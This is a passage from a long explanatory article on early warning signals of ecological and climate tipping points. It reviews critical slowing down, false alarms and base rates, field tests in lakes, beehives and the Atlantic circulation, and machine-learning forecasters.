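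Ritchie and colleagues tested the recovery rate in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. Fresh water entered the ocean at a rate that rose for 100 years, held steady and then fell over 200 years, without crossing a threshold. The circulation survived when the steady period lasted 300 years and collapsed when it lasted 400. They added noise to the 300-year schedule and compared 100 runs that collapsed with 100 that did not. Throughout the schedule, the recovery rate separated the two groups no better than chance.

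Their alternative is to calculate which present states will recover and which will collapse under the rest of the planned forcing, then measure how far the system is from the boundary between them. This measure was also useless while the fresh water was increasing, but it improved during the steady period, and by the end of that period it separated the runs that collapsed from those that recovered almost perfectly. The salinity of the northern Atlantic did about as well, but only with an alarm level that changed over time, which they could set because they already knew which runs had collapsed.

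The boundary method requires the system's equations, its current state and the future course of the driver, but no record of the past. An agent that controls the driver can supply that future course from its own plans, but it would seldom have the equations. This test also favored the method because the same model produced both the runs and the boundary. Researchers are also training machine-learning indicators on rate-induced tipping, as in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026).

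Without a good model, an agent could track the lag, the distance between where the system is and where it would settle if the driver stopped. It could measure this by pausing and seeing how far the system drifts. Ashwin and colleagues give a rough rule that the lag equals the speed of the valley divided by the recovery rate, and that the system tips when the lag exceeds a certain radius. The radius is hard to choose. In the moving-valley model, using the full distance to the ridge as the radius gives a speed limit four times too high, because the pull toward the floor weakens near the ridge.

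A fast-changing driver also shortens the warning before an ordinary threshold. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) used a metre-long air duct with an electrically heated mesh inside. When they raised the heating very slowly, the air stayed quiet until about 600 watts and then broke into loud, self-sustaining oscillations, an instability that can wreck rocket engines. When they instead raised the voltage steadily, AC1 gave a warning well before the oscillations, but the warning time shrank as an inverse power of the rate of increase. Variance rose only at about the time the oscillations began.

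The oscillations also started late. At 120 millivolts per second they began about 470 watts past the threshold, and on the fastest ramps the duct stayed quiet until after the heating had stopped rising. An agent that judged each step by its immediate effect would have concluded that the whole ramp was safe. To avoid this, it would have to wait at least several recovery times between steps, and longer near a threshold, where recovery is slowest.

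### Chance and single shocks

Now suppose that grazing stays at c = 2.0, well short of the pasture's threshold. Random shocks will eventually push the plants over the ridge, after an average wait of roughly

C exp(2ΔU/s²)

This is Kramers' formula, from statistical physics. ΔU is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, s is the strength of the shocks, and C depends on how sharply the floor and ridge curve. For the pasture at c = 2.0, ΔU is about 2 and C is about 17. The average wait is about 150 million units of time if s = 0.5, but about 900 if s = 1. The linear theory gives an AC1 of 0.62 in both cases.

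Only the variance depends on the shock strength s, so a rise in variance with a steady AC1 suggests that the shocks are getting stronger while the valley stays the same. This can give warning of a shift only if the shocks grow gradually. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* predicts no warning before a single large shock, and it found no consistent warning in simulations where the shocks were large but constant.

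Records of chance shifts can still appear to contain warnings. The ecologist John Drake argued from such records that forecasting purely random transitions might be possible. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the same pattern precedes any large excursion. They simulated systems with and without a second stable state, selected the stretches in which the system drifted by chance far from its usual level, and found that variance and autocorrelation rose in both kinds of system. A run of shocks in one direction raises these indicators as it carries the system away, whether or not a second stable state exists. The pattern also develops as fast as the excursion, which leaves little time to act. Their argument seems right, because an indicator that behaves the same way in a system that cannot tip gives no information about the risk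 of tipping.

Conversely, inferring from missing signs that a shift happened by chance is less secure. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) analysed an ice core record of Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt climate changes during the last glacial period. They ruled out a bifurcation and concluded that noise probably caused the events, which would then have "very limited predictability". According to Ritchie and Sieber, they based this on variance that did not rise and autocorrelation that was inconclusive. But a later paper by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, which shares an author with the 2010 study, shows that a system can approach a real threshold without detectable signs.

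*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests watching skewness and flickering where slowing down gives no useful warning. Flickering cannot warn of extinction, however, because it requires the system to cross the ridge and come back, and an extinct population cannot come back.

For noise-induced tipping, an agent would do better to estimate the size of the shocks and the distance to the ridge separately. Forecasts of the shocks, such as drought forecasts, may be more informative than the pasture's own record. The agent's own action can also be the shock. For example, ordering three quarters of the plants mowed at c = 2.0 would tip the pasture at once, and no earlier AC1 reading would have ruled that out. The agent can protect against this only by comparing the size of each planned action with the distance to the ridge before taking it.

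### When the signs run backwards

Variance and autocorrelation can fall before a shift if the valley narrows instead of flattening. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) explains why, using a valley whose walls stay the same height as it narrows. The sides become steeper, so the system returns faster from each disturbance. But the ridge is also closer, so shocks of the same strength push the system to it sooner.

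If the valley shrinks to half its width, the recovery rate rises fourfold and the variance falls to a quarter. An AC1 of 0.62 would drop to 0.15. Under the standard theory, these changes would suggest that the system had become much safer, but the average wait before it tips would also fall to a quarter.

Titus and colleagues simulated a species that loses territory to a competitor and dies out if its numbers fall below a critical size. Across 5,000 runs, variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half as the territory shrank, and no population survived beyond 871 units of time. This result depends on the model's assumption that random shocks do not get smaller as the population shrinks. If they shrank in proportion, the population would be less likely to fall below the critical size and die out.

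A drop in both indicators can therefore mean either that the valley has narrowed or that it has deepened, which makes a shift less likely. If a valley flattens and narrows at once, the effects can cancel and leave no trend. Titus and colleagues conclude that neither slowing down nor speeding up is a reliable guide without prior knowledge of how the landscape can change. For an agent, that would mean tracking both the fluctuations and whatever narrows the valley, such as the area of habitat left.

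### Systems with many parts

A true bifurcation can also give almost no warning when it involves only one part of a large system. The previous section showed how unrelated fluctuations can hide a rise in variance, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that they hide a rise in autocorrelation too. In the same example, the rancher's measurement includes unrelated fluctuations with a variance of 5 s². If these do not carry over from one observation to the next, the measured AC1 is 0.11 at c = 2.0 and 0.28 at c = 2.5, while the plants' own AC1 is 0.62 and 0.83. The measured AC1 still rises, but a recovery rate calculated from 0.28 would be more than six times too high.

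Very close to the threshold, the slowing part dominates and the signs reappear, but by then there may be little time to act. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) gives a related example that does not depend on measuring the wrong thing. One part of the system always recovers at about the same speed, while another is approaching a threshold but at first recovers faster. An observer who tracks the slowest recovery, as the standard theory advises, sees the steady part and finds no trend. The slowdown becomes visible only when the endangered part recovers more slowly than the steady part, shortly before it tips.

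The choice of variable also matters in systems with inertia, such as heavy machinery. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen find that the variance of such a system's position grows as a fold approaches, while the variance of its velocity stays constant. An agent that logged only rates of change could therefore miss the signal. If the damping is strong, the autocorrelation of the position is always close to 1, so it can rise only slightly.

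They warn against treating a lack of signals as evidence that a system is far from a threshold. They suggest fitting a model of the full dynamics to the data, which uses more information than variance and autocorrelation do, but they do not test this. An agent could at least monitor several variables and treat a flat indicator as uninformative.

### Cascades

One system's shift can set off another's. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues modelled a slow "upstream" system influencing a "downstream" one that responds 20 times faster, both with fold thresholds. They extrapolated the square of each system's recovery rate, as in the pasture example, and checked how well the result predicted a shift within a fixed time.

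For a system like the upstream one, the method worked well close to the threshold, but its skill dropped quickly for longer forecasts. For the downstream system, success depended on how the two were connected. When the downstream system responded in proportion to the upstream state, pressure on it built up before the upstream shift, and the method kept some skill. When the downstream system was affected only during the upstream shift, the method did no better than guessing until that shift was under way, because pressure on the downstream system had not been growing and there was no declining recovery rate to measure.

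They suggest that melting ice in Greenland could affect the Atlantic overturning circulation in this way, because fresh water would flow into the ocean fastest midway through the ice sheet's own collapse. The ocean's record from before the collapse might then look entirely normal.

An agent responsible for a downstream system would therefore need to monitor the systems that feed into it, including those the agent does not control. It would also need to know how the systems are connected, because once an upstream shift begins, the remaining warning time is at most about as long as that shift.

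## How reliable have the warnings been in nature?

Warning signals have appeared before some real regime shifts, mostly in experiments set up to produce them. In ordinary monitoring records they have usually done little better than chance. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, offer a useful way to work out why, by putting three tests to any proposed warning:

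1. Can the system undergo the kind of shift that slowing down precedes?
2. Can an observer detect the slowing in the data that exist?
3. Does the signal predict the shift better than simpler measures of the system's condition?

Proverbio and colleagues tried all three tests on honeybee colonies, which passed the first but failed the other two.

### Can the system have such a shift?

The researchers began with the health of a single bee. Nobody has reliable equations for it, so they used a diagram from earlier work of which factors help or harm others. In the diagram, pathogens weaken a bee's immunity and immunity suppresses pathogens, so a small rise in pathogens can feed on itself. Every loop in the diagram reinforces change, apart from each factor's limits on its own growth, which makes two stable states possible. But any reliable measurement of a bee's health kills the bee, so nobody can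 track whether a bee is recovering more slowly from disturbances.

For whole colonies, they analysed three published models in which the driver is the death rate of foraging bees. All three collapse through a transcritical bifurcation, a threshold at which the healthy state shrinks smoothly to zero and beyond which only the empty hive is stable. Recovery slows there as it does at a fold, but the population does not drop suddenly from a high level. With the simplest model's standard settings, the stable colony has about 7,400 adult bees at a forager death rate of 0.25 a day, 3,300 at 0.30 and 260 at 0.35, and it disappears at about 0.355. The pasture lost only a fifth of its plants over most of the distance to its threshold, whereas this colony loses more than half its bees by halfway, so a beekeeper who could count them would hardly need a statistical warning.

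O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, asked the same question about lakes, the standard example of alternative stable states. They used long plankton records from nine lakes, with separate series for the algae and the tiny animals that eat them, for a total of 18. To count as having shifted through a fold, a series had to jump at some date and also jump when plotted against the lake's temperature and nutrients. Its values also had to cluster around two levels, and the two branches had to overlap, which is a sign of hysteresis.

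Four of the 18 series met the criteria. They included the algae in Lake Washington but not the animals, although the animals also changed abruptly. The literature reports a regime shift in Lake Mendota, but neither of that lake's series met the criteria.

Ecologists disagree about how common such thresholds are. O'Brien and colleagues report that neither a study of lake chlorophyll nor a global meta-analysis of how ecosystems respond to stress found consistent evidence of multiple stable states or tipping points. They want predictive ecology to move away from the idea of critical transitions. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes take the older view that classic examples "pervade ecology". Their examples include clear and cloudy lakes, grassy and bare rangelands, reefs covered by coral or by algae, and forests that can become savanna.

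Each side's evidence has a weakness. Hysteresis shows up in a record only if the driver has eased at some point, so a lake under steadily rising pressure could have a fold and still fail the lake study's criteria. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and call their classifications a best guess. A list of classic examples does not show how many ecosystems people examined to find them, and some entries may be sharp but reversible responses, which look nearly the same in a record. The sceptics seem to have the better case on how common folds are, but in some systems experiments or known feedbacks make a threshold likely. An agent managing an unfamiliar ecosystem should therefore not assume that a fold exists, and it would learn more from looking for reinforcing feedbacks than from the general literature.

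### Can anyone detect the signal?

The best evidence that slowing can be detected in the field comes from a whole-lake experiment on two small lakes in northern Michigan (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*). Small plankton-eating fish, especially pumpkinseed sunfish, dominated one lake, and largemouth bass dominated the other. *Passing the point of no return* (Seekell, 2016) explains the feedback that keeps each kind of fish dominant. Sunfish compete with young bass, so few bass grow up where sunfish are plentiful. Once there are enough adult bass to keep sunfish numbers low, more young bass survive and the bass population sustains itself.

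The team tried to shift the sunfish lake slowly to bass. It held 39 adult bass at the start, and they added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009. They left the other lake alone for comparison. By late August 2009 the treated lake also held about 1,280 young bass. A year later, its small fish were about as scarce as those in the comparison lake.

Each summer the team sampled both lakes daily, and floating sensors measured chlorophyll, a proxy for algae, every five minutes. They calculated each indicator from the previous 28 days of data. In the treated lake, variance was high for most of summer 2009, and for several weeks in July AC1 was close to 1 and the recovery rate was close to zero. The same signs returned in 2010 and lasted until late July. According to Seekell, the comparison lake showed no warning signs. Carpenter and colleagues date the first warnings to more than a year before the food web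 had finished changing, and Seekell dates them to up to a year and a half before the tipping point.

This is strong evidence because the team controlled the driver and had predicted the response from a model of the lake. The untreated lake had the same weather, which rules out a wet or hot summer as the cause. The two lakes started in different states, but in the three years before the experiment chlorophyll had varied slightly less in the treated lake, so the later rise in variability was new.

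This evidence also comes from a single treated lake, under conditions that Carpenter and colleagues describe as ideal. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a second lake for comparison. Most managers have none of these advantages, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* says that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring. The clearest signals also came in the same summer as the boom in young bass, which an ordinary fish survey would have revealed. The team did not test whether removing bass after the first warning would have stopped the shift, so the year or more of notice may not have been enough to prevent it.

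Seekell's own indicator relies less on the second lake. It tests whether large fluctuations cluster, which economists call conditional heteroskedasticity, and has a built-in cut-off for a warning. In this experiment it was the most powerful indicator that the team tried and the best at avoiding false alarms.

Unlike lakes, laboratory populations can be replicated. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) cites an experiment by Drake and Griffen (2010) that allowed replicate populations to be compared with controls. The experiment supports the prediction that slowing and rising variance occur near a transcritical bifurcation as well as near a fold. Such evidence shows that the theory works on living things. However, a manager has only one record of one system and no controls, so a method that relies on comparing groups of populations may not help.

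Proverbio and colleagues estimated how much data would be needed from a single colony. They simulated the simplest bee model with random shocks at ten forager death rates, from far below the threshold to just short of it, and checked whether variance and AC1 rose with the death rate. With a year of data, they found no lasting significant trend at any sampling frequency, even with ten readings a day. The trends became significant only with about 1,600 days of data and readings more often than every 100 days.

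Proverbio and colleagues describe this as about four years, already far too long for a colony that mites can kill in one or two. But each point in their analysis used ten separate records of that length, one for each death rate, so it actually requires 16,000 days, or about 44 years, of observation. The death rate in a real hive also would not stay constant throughout each four-year record.

Counting the bees in a real hive means inspecting every comb, so researchers have proposed measuring hive temperature instead, since a healthy colony keeps its nest near 35°C in summer. But temperature tracked the number of bees only loosely. In several hives the temperature stayed steady for weeks while the number of bees fell, and in others it dropped while the number held steady or grew. The temperature fluctuations were also strongly correlated from one moment to the next, whereas the standard formulas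 assume independent shocks.

### Does it predict better than something simpler?

The temperature records came from ten hives in two apiaries 4 kilometres apart in northern Italy. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Beekeepers treated five colonies against the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* and left five untreated. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated colonies died.

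Variance and AC1 often rose as the season went on, particularly in the infested hives, so looking at those hives alone might have seemed to confirm the theory. Proverbio and colleagues measured how well each trend separated the colonies that died from those that survived. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing, and below 0.5 if the indicator tended to predict the opposite outcome.

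| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising AC1 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best of these indicators is a simple fall in colony temperature, which doesn't rely on the theory of critical slowing down. Such a fall is expected near a transcritical bifurcation, where the average state declines all the way to the threshold. It is still a weak predictor, because healthy colonies also cool as winter approaches. Only four of the ten colonies died, so none of the scores is precise.

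The alarm dates reported by Proverbio and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that even a modest alarm could be useful if it came a month early. They picked the alarm level that best separated the hives and applied it to the 20-minute readings, and the alarm eventually went off in all ten hives. The median date was 20 September for the infested hives and 23 September for the treated ones. With daily averages, the alarm went off in every surviving colony and missed two of the four that died.

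Mite treatment was a much simpler predictor. Someone who knew only which colonies had been treated for mites, and guessed that the rest would die, would have been right about nine out of ten. The experiment was designed around infestation, so this overstates how well mites predict deaths elsewhere. But it suggests that an agent should look first at the pressure it is applying to a system. The agent usually knows more about that pressure than about the system's fluctuations, and the pressure may be the better guide.

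In the larger lake study, O'Brien and colleagues divided the plankton data into 44 series that were heading for a shift through a fold and 242 that were not, then tested how well each method told them apart. They first chose the smoothing and seasonal correction that gave each method its best results on the lakes that did shift, so the scores are inflated.

Most methods were right about half the time. The standard procedure, which applies a moving window to one species at a time, was right 29 per cent of the time on yearly data. The best approach combined several species and used a window that grew as new data arrived. It was right 59 per cent of the time on monthly data and 71 per cent on yearly data, but the 95 per cent interval for the yearly figure runs from 47 to 87 per cent.

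Overall accuracy can also hide how often a method raises false alarms. The best all-round indicator tracked whichever combination of species had the most persistent fluctuations. On monthly data it detected 62 per cent of approaching shifts, but it also raised an alarm in 51 per cent of the series with no shift approaching, so an alarm would have given an agent almost no information about whether a shift was coming.

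### Why false alarms are so common

Researchers long paid more attention to missed shifts than to false alarms, partly because of how they chose their examples. The usual test takes a record that ends in a collapse and looks for a signal before it. This measures the probability of a signal given a shift, but a manager needs the probability of a shift given a signal, which can be far lower. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

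Suppose that an indicator gives an alarm before 80 per cent of shifts and in 20 per cent of cases where no shift is coming. Suppose also that one system in a hundred is approaching a shift. Among 10,000 systems:

- 100 are approaching a shift, and the alarm sounds in 80 of them.
- 9,900 are not, and the alarm sounds in 1,980 of them.

Of the 2,060 alarms, 80 are real, so the chance of a shift after an alarm is 3.9 per cent. This is Bayes' theorem, which Proverbio and colleagues apply to warning signals in the form

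P(shift | alarm) = P(alarm | shift) × P(shift) / P(alarm)

The alarm still raises the risk almost fourfold, from 1 per cent to 3.9 per cent. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If one system in five were approaching a shift, the same alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance, so the dispute over how common thresholds are affects what an agent should conclude from an alarm. With the detection and false alarm rates of the lake indicator above, a 1 per cent risk would rise only to 1.2 per cent.

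Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching additional shifts. Raising detection from 80 to 100 per cent increases the chance that an alarm is real from 3.9 per cent to 4.8, while cutting the false alarm rate from 20 per cent to 2 increases it to 29. Frequent checking produces more false alarms. An agent that ran twelve independent checks a year, each with a 20 per cent false alarm rate, would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing was wrong. Checks on overlapping data are not independent, so the actual chance would be lower, but an agent can also check far more than twelve times a year.

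An agent can estimate its error rates in advance. *Quantifying Limits* proposes fitting two simple models to the record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting toward a fold, and simulating 500 new records from each. The overlap between the two sets of results shows how often a record of that length and quality would lead to a wrong conclusion. Common indicators had severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. Comparing the two fitted models directly worked better, but neither model covers shifts that occur without slowing.

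Some false alarms come from real changes in a system that bring it no closer to a threshold. Take grass that depends on soil moisture, and let x and y be their deviations from normal:

dx/dt = −x + ky + shocks

dy/dt = −2y + shocks

Here k is how strongly moisture affects the grass. The grass does not affect the moisture, so the two recovery rates are 1 and 2 whatever the value of k, and the system never approaches a threshold. But a wet spell now makes the grass grow before it settles back, and a larger k means a larger and longer excursion. If both kinds of shock have strength s, the variance of the grass is

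s²(1/2 + k²/12)

When k increases from 0 to 10, this variance rises from 0.5 s² to 8.8 s², and AC1 for readings one unit of time apart rises from 0.37 to 0.59. Both standard indicators rise strongly even though the system does not become less stable. Mathematicians call such a system non-normal, meaning its parts are coupled so unevenly that disturbances can grow for a while before they fade.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a paper about the IdeaHorizon team's platform for scientific agents, describes a research campaign that tested how often this fools the standard detector. Over 50 hours, AI agents ran simulations and wrote a manuscript while a human investigator gave at least 23 instructions. The simulations used linear systems of ten variables whose recovery rates stayed constant. The detector raised an alarm in 94 to 100 per cent of cases when non-normality increased over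 time, but in about 3 per cent, the rate expected by chance, when non-normality was strong but constant.

The second result refuted the campaign's original hypothesis that non-normality alone causes false alarms, so the manuscript's revised claim is that growing non-normality causes them. The proposed mechanism also failed to reproduce in a nonlinear model of interacting species, which remains an open question in the manuscript. The effect is therefore well supported in linear systems, where the algebra above also predicts it, but nobody yet knows how often it occurs in ecosystems. An agent gradually tightening the links between parts of a system would have particular reason to check for it.

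### The Atlantic

The Atlantic overturning circulation raises all of these problems. Evidence from past climates, theory and some model simulations suggest that it has a second, much weaker state, so it plausibly passes the first test, but researchers disagree about whether it passes the second.

Direct measurements of the circulation in the northern Atlantic go back only to 2004. For earlier years, researchers use an index based on ship and satellite records of sea-surface temperature. The index is the average for the subpolar North Atlantic minus the average for the whole ocean. In 2021 the climate scientist Niklas Boers reported that this index had been recovering more slowly from disturbances, as it would if the circulation were losing stability.

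The slowing might have come from the records themselves. Early observations are sparse, and as they become more numerous, random errors average out and variance falls for reasons unrelated to the ocean. Some methods of filling gaps also carry old values forward, which adds persistence that looks like slowing. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints of the Atlantic* (Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues, 2023) checked this by generating thousands of versions of the temperature history consistent with its known errors. The loss of recovery speed was significant at the 5 per cent level in 86 per cent of versions for a data set that leaves gaps empty, and in 65 per cent for one that fills them.

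The slowing therefore still appears after accounting for the data problems, though not in every version. Variance showed no overall trend, probably because the number of observations grew. The windows were also 60 years long, so a record that starts in 1850 has room for fewer than three that don't overlap.

Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues (*No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations*, October 2026) looked for the same signal in 27 climate models' simulations of 1850 to 2014. None of the models showed critical slowing down in the temperature index. Most also showed none in the simulated circulation itself, although a few individual runs did.

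Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues infer from this that the observed slowing probably comes from the circulation, and that the real circulation could be losing stability while the simulated ones are not. The models include many processes that affect North Atlantic temperatures, and these processes did not produce slowing in the index in any of the models. The result could also be taken as a reason to doubt the observed signal.

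This argument by elimination assumes that the models represent every other process that could slow the index. But the models failed to reproduce the observed slowing, possibly because they lack whatever caused it, which need not be the circulation. Model output also has no gaps from missing ship reports, so the comparison cannot rule out that a flaw in the records produced the slowing. The argument does make some natural explanations less likely, and it should modestly raise one's estimate that the circulation is involved.

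Others question the inference from the index to a collapse. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, argue that such signals have alternative explanations and that resilience can fall without a tipping point ahead. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened so far. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) raises the possibility of a partial collapse, in which case the warning would depend on which part of the circulation someone measured.

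Forecasting a date is harder still. In 2023 Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted a one-variable fold model to a temperature index and extrapolated it to estimate when the circulation might collapse. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, concluded that historical observations cannot support such predictions. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential collapse*, made the same case against Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's estimate. Several of these critics, including Boers, also worked on the studies that found slowing. They accept slowing as a possible sign of lost stability, but not as a way to predict when a collapse would happen.

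In a statement from AWI, the German polar research institute, Skiba recommends combining any signal with a prior estimate of how likely the tipping point is, and allowing for other mechanisms that could produce the same signal. This is the base-rate calculation again, but every number in it is uncertain for the Atlantic circulation. There is only one such circulation and no untreated copy to compare it with, so nobody can count how often this signal has been correct.

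## Can machine learning forecast a threshold better?

Variance and AC1 each reduce a window of data to a single number. Researchers have tried two ways of using more of the record with machine learning. Some simulate many systems that approach thresholds, train a neural network to recognise the patterns that precede each kind of threshold, and apply it to real records. Others train a network to forecast one system and look for when its forecasts fail. Both approaches have beaten the standard indicators in simulations, but neither has yet proved reliable at forecasting real shifts.

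### Classifiers trained on simulated systems

Very different systems behave alike close to a threshold, as the earlier reduction of every fold to dx/dt = μ − x² showed. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, reasoned that a network trained on enough invented systems might therefore recognise an approaching threshold in a real system it had never seen. They built the training data as follows:

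1. Generate random equations for two interacting variables.
2. Search each set of equations for a fold, a Hopf bifurcation (the onset of oscillations) or a transcritical bifurcation (the gradual kind in the bee models).
3. Simulate each system with random shocks, once with the driver rising steadily to the threshold and once with the driver fixed.
4. Discard everything after any early jump, subtract the trend, and rescale what remains.

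The network learned to label each record as fold, Hopf, transcritical or neutral. One version trained on 500,000 records of 500 points and another on 200,000 records of 1,500 points. On simulated records held back from training, they achieved F1 scores of 84.2 and 88.2 per cent. (F1 combines how many of the labels are right with how many of the true cases the network finds.)

Knowing the type of threshold would help a manager prepare, but folds and transcritical bifurcations are hard to tell apart. If y is a small deviation from the stable state, the standard forms give

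near a fold: dy/dt = −2√μ y − y²

near a transcritical bifurcation: dy/dt = −μy − y²

At any one moment these equations have the same form, so a short record isn't enough to tell them apart. As the driver advances, the recovery rate falls slowly and then steeply toward a fold, but it falls evenly toward a transcritical bifurcation. A network given only the detrended fluctuations would therefore need a long record to identify the type of threshold. Bury and colleagues did not establish which features their network uses.

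They tested the network on three models and three sets of real records. One model was the pasture from earlier sections in different units, and the others described predators and prey, and disease and vaccination. The real records covered past losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean, ancient climate shifts, and the onset of oscillations in a heated air duct. In six of eight comparisons, the network was much better than variance or AC1 at distinguishing records that led to a transition from records that didn't. It only matched AC1 on the ancient climate shifts, and all three methods were close to guessing when they used the number of infectious people in the disease model.

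These were favourable tests, because Bury and colleagues chose real records in which earlier researchers had already reported slowing before a known shift. For the Mediterranean sediments, the "no transition" records were artificial series generated by a simple statistical model, so the network may partly have been distinguishing real data from artificial data. The network also does not predict when a transition will happen.

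*Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) trained a similar network and applied it to climate and population records. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to five kinds of threshold in systems that change in steps, such as yearly generations.

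### Learning to recognise a driver that moves too fast

Calculating a critical rate, as in the moving-valley model, requires the system's equations. In *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks on simulated runs of three model systems. Because of random shocks, some runs tipped and others did not under the same driver. The networks learned to estimate each run's probability of tipping and gave early warnings in all three systems.

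In the moving-valley model, the danger depends on how far the system trails the valley floor, and subtracting the trend from the data can remove that information. Du Plessis and colleagues note that leaving the trend in may help a network when a system is far from its settled state.

Huang and colleagues' networks could forecast only at lead times fixed beforehand. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) removes this restriction for the Atlantic overturning circulation. Its network trained on simulated runs that combined an approaching threshold, random shocks and a fast-changing driver, which is closer to what a real system would face.

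### What later tests found

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*. Their own network, TipPFN, estimates how much of the distance to the threshold remains, from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the threshold). It can also use complete example records from the same system, including ones that ended in a shift, without retraining.

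The table gives AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first two columns of scores are averages over five models in which the system approaches a threshold slowly and four models of rate-induced tipping. The other columns use real data from brain recordings before seizures, an experiment on heat-driven sound, and laboratory populations of water fleas heading for extinction.

| Method | Slow approach | Rate-induced | Seizures | Heat-driven sound | Water fleas |
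|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 2021 bifurcation classifier | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2024 rate-induced network | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| TipPFN, no examples | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| TipPFN, two examples | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The 2021 classifier outperformed rising variance when the driver slowly approached a threshold, as its training would suggest. It did worse than guessing on rate-induced tipping and no better than chance on the real data. TipPFN also performed at about chance on all three real data sets when it had no examples. Two examples helped it greatly on the water flea data but not on the seizure or sound experiment data.

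The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older networks. They need at least 500 data points, and Sevinchan and colleagues gave them windows of at most 128, stretched or padded to fit. TipPFN also received extra variables, which in some of the simulations contained information about the driver. But even with records of their intended length, the older networks performed worse than TipPFN on six of eight simulated systems. The 2021 classifier performed well on the sound experiment when the researchers used only its probability for a Hopf bifurcation, but a user would have to know in advance to look for one.

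A larger network would probably not solve the problem. In tests on 12 simulated systems, Sevinchan and colleagues cut TipPFN from 210 million parameters to 140,000, and its average score fell only from 0.893 to 0.857. Supplying relevant examples made a much bigger difference. An agent managing one lake has no earlier collapse of that lake to use as an example, but an agent running hundreds of similar pumps may have records of several failures. The pumps would have to be closely alike, because examples from a differently configured version of the same system lowered the scores.

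The driver's history might also help, and an agent that sets the driver has that history. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* describes a network that uses the driver's record together with the system's to predict where the threshold lies. In the same comparison, the network averaged only 0.44 on the simulated systems, although it too had to work with shortened records.

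A classifier's answer can also depend on the length of the record. *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection* (Grohganz et al., 2026) trained a network to recognise only folds and applied it to ancient climate records, with a check that flags records unlike the training data. But Laiming Zhang, one of the paper's referees, pointed out that the 500-point and 1,500-point versions of the network gave opposite answers for some events, including an abrupt warming about 56 million years ago. The paper also examined only intervals before known events, so it does not show how often the network would report a fold in an uneventful period. Zhang added that a fold label is not evidence of irreversibility, because the records stop before the shift and so contain nothing about recovery.

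Du Plessis and colleagues likewise warn that classifiers are still prone to false alarms on systems outside their training data. They also question what it means for a network to give a probability of 1 well before a shift, when the driver could still change. When an agent controls the driver, a probability of 1 can mean only that the shift will happen if the driver keeps changing much as it did in the training simulations.

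### Forecasting until the forecast breaks down

The alternative is to train a model on the system being forecast instead of on invented systems. Researchers at Caltech, the University of Colorado Boulder and Nvidia developed the most fully worked-out example, the recurrent neural operator. They described it in a 2023 preprint and then in PNAS (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2026, *Tipping point forecasting in nonstationary dynamics on function spaces*). A neural operator is a network whose inputs and outputs are whole functions, such as the air velocity at every point around a wing, so the same network works on coarse and fine grids. "Recurrent" means it also carries a memory of earlier inputs, which helps when the system's behaviour is drifting.

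The method has four steps:

1. Train the network on the system's behaviour before any threshold, so that it predicts the next interval from the preceding ones.
2. Give it recent observations, then feed each prediction back in as the next input until the forecast reaches the chosen horizon.
3. Measure how far the forecast violates a known physical law, such as conservation of mass.
4. Raise an alarm if the violation exceeds a set level.

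The network has learned only how the system behaves before the threshold, so its forecasts should go wrong beyond it. Bad forecasts tend to violate physical laws, so a violation suggests an error in the forecast, not that the real system will break the law. Anyone with the right variables can check whether a forecast conserves mass without waiting to see what the system does.

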